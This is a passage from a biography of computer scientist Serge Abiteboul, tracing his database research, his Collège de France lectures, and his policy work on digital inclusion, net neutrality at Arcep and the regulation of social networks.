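After Xyleme, which had tried to collect the Web's data in one place, Abiteboul worked on leaving the data where it was. He told Winslett that the official query language for XML did not address the real problem, because it queried a local store while XML was meant for exchanging data between machines. With Omar Benjelloun, Ioana Manolescu, Tova Milo and others, he developed Active XML, in which a document may contain calls to services elsewhere on the Web. For instance, a cinema guide could list its films directly and include a call that fetches tonight's times from each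 theatre. In 2008 he won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for Webdam, a project on the foundations of Web data management that ran until the end of 2013. One result was WebdamLog, a version of the rule language Datalog for data spread over many machines. In *Sciences des données*, a summary of his 2012 teaching, Abiteboul presents WebdamLog as a continuation of his work on distributed Datalog.

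Verso, the research group Abiteboul had joined at Rocquencourt, had moved to a new Inria centre at Saclay, south of Paris, to be closer to the university at Orsay. There it merged with Marie-Christine Rousset's group on knowledge representation, the study of how to express facts and rules so that a machine can reason with them. Abiteboul thought the Web needed both specialities. He managed the merged group, Gemo, for five years.

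In 2009 he joined the computer science laboratory of the École normale supérieure (ENS) de Cachan, a selective school near Paris. The school made him an affiliated professor, an honorary title, in May 2014. According to ENS Paris-Saclay's *Serge Abiteboul*, the title was meant to formalise his strong ties to the school. Since 2016 he has worked in a research team at the ENS in Paris, while remaining an Inria researcher.

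Most of his honours date from these years. In 1998 he received the Innovation Award, for contributions of lasting value to databases, from SIGMOD, the database section of the Association for Computing Machinery. He also received two test-of-time awards, each for a paper that had remained influential for about a decade, from SIGMOD in 2004 and from PODS, the main conference on database theory, in 2008. The French Académie des sciences gave him its computer science prize in 2007 and elected him a member in 2008. Academia Europaea elected him in 2011. The Royal Society gave him its Milner Award in 2013 for database research that the ENS page describes as having "significant scientific and industrial impact".

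### The year at the Collège de France

In 2011–2012, Abiteboul held the one-year chair in computing, which Inria supports, at the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose professors give free public lectures. In the Collège's *Introducing Serge Abiteboul*, its administrator, Pierre Corvol, called him the most cited French researcher in mathematics and computer science, according to Google Scholar. Abiteboul gave his inaugural lecture on 8 March 2012, International Women's Day, and dedicated it to women studying computer science, "so rare on our campuses". Most members of his own group in 2006 had been women. His course ran until 30 May, with Vianu, Vardi and Bancilhon among the guest speakers.

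The lecture moves from data to information to knowledge. Daily temperatures at a weather station are data, a graph of their average over time is information, and the fact that human activity is warming the Earth is knowledge. The lecture starts with relational databases, which Abiteboul argued succeeded because logic provided a common language that was simple for people and precise enough for machines.

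Search engines do a similar job for the Web with a far more primitive language, a list of keywords. Abiteboul attributed their speed to the way they divide the work. A fixed function assigns every word to one of, say, ten machines. The machine responsible for "France" stores the list of pages containing that word and answers every query about it. If the Web or the number of users grows, the company adds machines. To choose a few pages from millions, the engine relies on the links people have made. In this sense Google's ranking already draws on collective knowledge, although the people who add links don't intend them as votes.

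He admired this achievement but had several worries. Ranking by popularity makes popular pages more popular and pushes the others into obscurity. A link counts in a page's favour even if the person who wrote it is complaining about the page. He also asked who should decide whether to exclude pages that are racist or false, or that might upset a government. He found the power of search engines over information deeply unsettling, especially since one of them came close to a monopoly in Europe. He asked whether people should trust a ranking whose workings they could not know, and why it had to be secret. Companies can answer, as he had mentioned himself, that some sites cheat to rise in the results and a public formula would help them. That may justify hiding the details from website owners, but not from independent reviewers.

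The lecture then turned from links to systems that deliberately gather knowledge from users. Buyers rate sellers on eBay, volunteers write Wikipedia, and players of the game Foldit worked out the shape of an enzyme after experts had failed to. Users also make mistakes, so a system needs a way to decide whom to believe. Abiteboul described a method he had developed with three colleagues. If one user states that Alice was born in Romorantin and another that she was born in Sèvres, at least one is wrong. The program estimates which statements are true, uses that result to estimate how often each user errs, and then uses the error rates to reassess the statements. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing, which is another example of a fixpoint.

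In his view, such systems have two weaknesses. Users cannot tell how the system reached an answer, and the service improves as it collects more personal data. A social network therefore has an interest in protecting its customers' data, so that they do not leave, and an equally strong interest in collecting more.

The last stage is a "Web of knowledge", in which machines exchange facts and rules and reason with them. Abiteboul predicted that it was slowly coming. As with the bet on XML, he expected the Web to become more structured, but this time he expected software, rather than authors, to do the work by extracting most of the facts from text. He observed that people like writing in their own language and dislike filling in forms for machines. Yago, a collection of facts built from Wikipedia, held two million entities and 20 million relationships between them by 2011.

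He ended by saying that governments could use the Web to police or oppress their citizens, and that citizens could use it to keep watch on governments. The choice between these uses was mainly political, he said, but scientists should help build tools for controlling "the powerful forces: states and multinationals", and people needed both laws and technology to regain control of their personal data. His year at the Collège, before an audience very different from his usual one, turned him towards such questions. By 2014, he told Schafer, they took up part of his working time.

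## Digital policy: advisory council, Arcep and public writing, 2013–2026

In 2013, the year after his lectures at the Collège de France, Abiteboul joined the Conseil national du numérique (National Digital Council), which advises the French government, and worked in its group on digital inclusion. He told Schafer he had suspected that digital technology excluded some people, but that the problem had stayed abstract until he met people who struggled with it every day. The group's report, *Citoyens d'une société numérique*, called for a new inclusion policy covering access, digital literacy, human help and people's power to act. He left the council in 2016 or 2017 (his CV gives both dates).

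In the same interview, he argued that schools should teach computing on the same footing as mathematics and physics, and not only to future programmers. He said that doctors, plumbers and farmers also need it to avoid becoming slaves to software other people wrote.

He also wrote for the general public. By 2014 he had co-founded Binaire, a blog about computing hosted by the newspaper *Le Monde*, and he remains one of its editors. In 2017 he curated Terra Data, an exhibition at the Cité des sciences, a science museum in Paris. The same year he published *Le temps des algorithmes* with the logician Gilles Dowek. Its central claim is that people create algorithms and can choose what those algorithms do, so people are responsible for the results. The book won a prize for popular science in 2018.

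### Who controls personal data

By 2014 Abiteboul's research dealt with personal data. He told Schafer that people's messages, photographs and contacts were spread over perhaps ten online services, and no single search could cover them all. His example was Google Desktop, which had let people search all the files on their own computer. Google had dropped it because people no longer kept their data there.

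To a database researcher, this is a problem of how separate systems holding distributed data can work together, and who may see what. But Abiteboul said that the real difficulty lay outside the technology, because users had lost control of data that companies now held. He also asked how someone could remove a photograph from the Web, or keep Prism, an American surveillance programme, from collecting everything about them. In 2012 he had called for laws and technology, and he now also called for better practices and users who understood what was happening.

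Other researchers in his field were moving in the same direction. After an April 2016 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, Abiteboul, Arenas and colleagues (2017) published *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management*, an agenda that included ethics among its seven themes. They thought mathematical methods could help protect privacy, check that companies complied with regulations, and ensure that an analysis represented the underlying data fairly, but they said this work was only just beginning.

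In May 2023 Abiteboul wrote in L'Humanité Magazine that Facebook collected several petabytes of data a day, and that what a user left there was enough to infer their sexual, religious or political orientation with high probability. He added that the largest networks let users download their data, but few did so, and the files were hard to use. As an example of what a regulator could do about such practices, he cited the French data protection authority, which had fined TikTok five million euros, partly because users could accept tracking cookies much more easily than refuse them.

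The article also defended pseudonyms, which many people blame for online abuse. Abiteboul compared a pseudonymous user to someone walking through a big city, unknown to passers-by but traceable by the police after a crime. Networks must keep connection records, which usually identify the user. A pseudonym also lets someone discuss their homosexuality in a country that bans it, or keep their politics separate from their hobbies. The city comparison holds better for serious crimes than for everyday insults, since the records help only if somebody opens a case.

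### Six years on the board of Arcep

On 12 January 2018 François de Rugy, president of the National Assembly, appointed Abiteboul to the board of Arcep, the French telecoms and postal regulator, which later also took on press distribution. He started on 15 January and succeeded Jacques Stern, according to Arcep's *The President of the National Assembly appoints Serge Abiteboul* (2018). Xavier Merlin, a senior civil servant, replaced him on 12 January 2024 (Arcep, 2024).

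The board has seven members. The president of the Republic names three of them, including the chair, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament name the other four. Members serve six-year terms that cannot be revoked or renewed, so politicians have little influence over the members they have chosen.

The board makes its decisions collectively, and some of them settle disputes between companies. If an operator has installed fibre in a building and keeps a rival out, the rival can take the case to Arcep and get a solution in less than four months. Jean Cattan, who advised Arcep's chair from 2017 to 2020, gave this example around 2023 in an interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*.

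Arcep also enforces net neutrality, the rule that internet access providers must treat all traffic alike, under a 2015 EU regulation. Arcep's *Smartphones, tablets, voice assistants* (2018) called these devices the weak link in open internet access, because their makers can also restrict what users reach. Arcep (2018) explained in a comic strip that it had begun meeting manufacturers, developers and publishers about this issue in 2016. The report came out in February 2018, a month after Abiteboul joined the board, so he can have had little influence on it.

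Abiteboul made his own case for net neutrality in two articles that year. The American regulator had just repealed its neutrality rules, with effect from 11 June 2018. *Why the Internet must Remain Neutral* (2018), published in CNRS News, considers two reasons why providers might want to escape such rules. The first is quality, since heavy video traffic can disturb other services. Abiteboul replied that the most delicate uses, such as remote surgery, generally do not run over the public internet. He added that a provider free to slow traffic whenever it liked would have an excuse not to invest in its network.

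He took the second reason, money, more seriously. Why should the law protect Google and Facebook from a local operator that wants them to pay for carrying their data? Part of his answer was that large services already bear some of the cost. Netflix, for instance, keeps copies of its videos on servers in France so they do not have to cross the Atlantic for every viewer.

His main concern was for smaller companies. If an internet provider could charge a big music service to carry its traffic, the service could demand something in return, such as the blocking of a competitor. He expected small firms to lose first, and European operators, which were small compared with the American giants, to suffer in the end. By his reasoning, a rule that saves Google money can also protect its future rivals. He cited no case in which the harm he predicted had happened.

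Abiteboul (2018), in *Les déclinaisons de la neutralité*, extended the argument to both ends of the connection. A neutral network is of little use if one search engine handles more than 90% of searches, or if two app stores decide which apps people can install on their phones. Voice assistants worried him even more. When someone asks Amazon's Alexa for a song or a film, it often offers a single answer and so chooses the supplier for them. He asked what would remain of competition if a few programs chose for almost everyone, and he called the loss of choice a form of infantilisation. In his view, a company with that much power should be neutral in how it hosts and recommends other companies' services. He also applied this to search engines and social networks, which Arcep did not regulate.

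Abiteboul admitted that such a rule would be hard to enforce. Even connection speed is difficult to measure, because it depends on the device, its surroundings and the server at the other end. Search engines, whose secrecy had already troubled him in 2012, are even harder to check. Their results vary with the user and their location, so an outsider can rarely prove whether a search engine favours anyone.

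### The experiment with Facebook

Abiteboul's next assignment also centered on how to check a company from outside. In November 2018 the French president and Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a joint experiment on regulating social networks, starting with hate speech. The French team had seven experts from ministries and public bodies, with three rapporteurs. In May 2019 the Mission « Régulation des réseaux sociaux » delivered its report, *Créer un cadre français de responsabilisation des réseaux sociaux*. The report lists Abiteboul first among the seven members and names no head. According to his CV, he directed the mission jointly with Frédéric Potier, the prefect in charge of the government's work against racism, antisemitism and anti-LGBT hatred.

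In January and February 2019, the team spent several working days with Facebook in Paris, at its European headquarters in Dublin and at a moderation centre in Barcelona. Further meetings in March covered the algorithms that detect hateful posts and those that rank posts for each user. Facebook was welcoming but showed the team no detailed or confidential information. The report attributes this to the short timetable, the lack of any legal framework and the limits of Facebook's openness. According to the report, this did no harm because the team aimed to design rules, not to assess Facebook. The experience supports the report's main argument that a regulator needs a legal right to information because goodwill does not produce enough of it.

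The argument starts with Facebook's published estimate that 23 to 27 of every 10,000 content views on its site involved graphic violence. Nobody outside the company could check such a figure, because each user sees only their own selection of posts. Critics could point to individual posts that Facebook had failed to remove, but a few failures among billions of posts do not show whether the whole system works.

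Punishing a network for every illegal post would force the company to judge what was illegal, and its safest course would be to delete anything doubtful, which would harm free expression. The mission therefore took bank supervision as its model. A bank supervisor steps in when a bank has neglected the precautions that the rules require, whether or not a criminal has moved money through it.

Applied to social networks, this gives an independent regulator that leaves individual posts to the courts and oversees the systems that handle them. Large networks would have three duties:

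- to explain how they rank and target content;
- to explain how they write and apply their rules, including how long decisions take and how often they are wrong;
- to take care of their users, with enough staff and money to protect them from abuse by other members and from outside manipulation.

The regulator could open accounts under assumed names and examine the algorithms to check what a company said about itself. The company could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. After a public warning, the regulator could impose a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The mission had taken this figure from EU data protection law without studying it further.

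The proposal had gaps, some of which the mission acknowledged. The mission had not studied whether the rules would keep new competitors out. The proposal also did not cover private groups and encrypted messages, although hateful content was moving there, or networks such as 4chan that would refuse to cooperate. It also carried a political risk. The regulator could not judge posts, but the government would hold a "political dialogue" with the networks, which could extend to the content of their rules. According to the report, Facebook had already changed its rules under political pressure to protect refugees better. A less scrupulous government could use the same channel to have criticism of itself removed without passing a law.

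The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 follows a similar approach. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to the rest since February 2024.

| | French mission, 2019 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties | networks whose monthly users exceed a set share of a country's population, between 10% and 20% | platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population |
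| Main object of supervision | ranking and moderation systems | ranking and moderation systems, and the platform's own assessment of the risks it creates |
| Highest fine | 4% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Supervisor of the largest platforms | a regulator in each country where harm occurs | mainly the European Commission |

The mission had borrowed the duty of care from the English-speaking world, and its members had travelled to Berlin and London to study other countries' approaches. The resemblance therefore does not prove that the mission influenced the Act.

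The real disagreement is in the last row. Under the older European rule, only the country where a company had its headquarters could regulate it. The mission objected that this country had little reason to act while the others suffered the damage. It wanted every affected country to enforce a common EU regulation. Central supervision by the Commission also removes the advantage of being based in a lenient country, and avoids contradictory orders from 27 regulators. But it depends on the Commission having enough staff. Cattan told Forestier that the Commission had little more than a hundred people to oversee the whole European digital sector, while Arcep had 170 for French telecoms alone.

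### The case for open networks

In *We Are Social Media* (*Nous sommes les réseaux sociaux* in French), Abiteboul and Cattan (2022) looked for an alternative to supervision, which leaves the same companies in charge of the networks. They argued that people should not put their lives in the hands of a few American companies, but that governments should not regulate social media until it becomes sanitised either. They proposed a new model of regulation and, beyond that, networks with other business models and more say for their users. Abiteboul was still on Arcep's board when the book appeared in September 2022, but it expresses the authors' own views.

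Cattan, who became secretary general of the Conseil national du numérique, later made the case for open networks under his own name. His April 2025 article, *D'autres réseaux sociaux sont possibles* (Cattan, 2025), appeared in the journal of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association. Email works between competing providers because they all follow the same public protocol. A closed social network doesn't share a protocol with its competitors, so anyone who leaves it loses touch with the people who stay. Mastodon consists of many separately run servers whose users can follow one another, and Cattan cited it and Bluesky as evidence that an open system is cheap and technically feasible.

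In the interview with Forestier, Cattan proposed that the law should require existing networks to accept outside applications, which would let users choose what they see and how. For example, if a network refused, on security grounds, an extension that hides certain content from children, a regulator would quickly decide who was right, as Arcep does for fibre. Cattan also imagined chatbots that read a user's networks and summarise what the user has missed. Such a chatbot would choose on the user's behalf, which is the defect Abiteboul had found in Alexa.

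Forestier objected that the big platforms would put obstacles in the way. Cattan agreed that this was quite possible and said public authorities had the job of overcoming them. He added that openness was in the companies' own interest, because networks that depend on capturing attention get worse until neither users nor advertisers are satisfied. This second reply is weak, because companies that believed it would open up without a law.

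Moderation is a harder problem. The 2019 proposal relies on a large company that a regulator can inspect and fine. An open network may consist of thousands of small servers, many too small to fall under the proposal's strictest duties and some run by people who ignore the rules. In a 2025 article, Cattan insists that the law must still apply and that the state must pay for enforcing it offline. This answer is consistent, but it shifts to the public some of the cost that the 2019 report placed on the companies.

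### Present positions

According to his CV, last updated in 2024 or later, Abiteboul is still an emeritus researcher at Inria and a member of the computer science laboratory at the ENS in Paris. He has chaired the scientific council of the DGFiP, the French tax administration, since 2023. He has sat on the boards of the Inria Foundation and the Sopra Steria Foundation since 2021, and has been on the scientific council of La main à la pâte, which promotes science teaching in schools, since 2022. He also co-founded the Blaise Pascal Foundation, which supports outreach in mathematics and computing, and chaired its strategic council from 2017 until 2021 or 2023 (his CV gives both dates).
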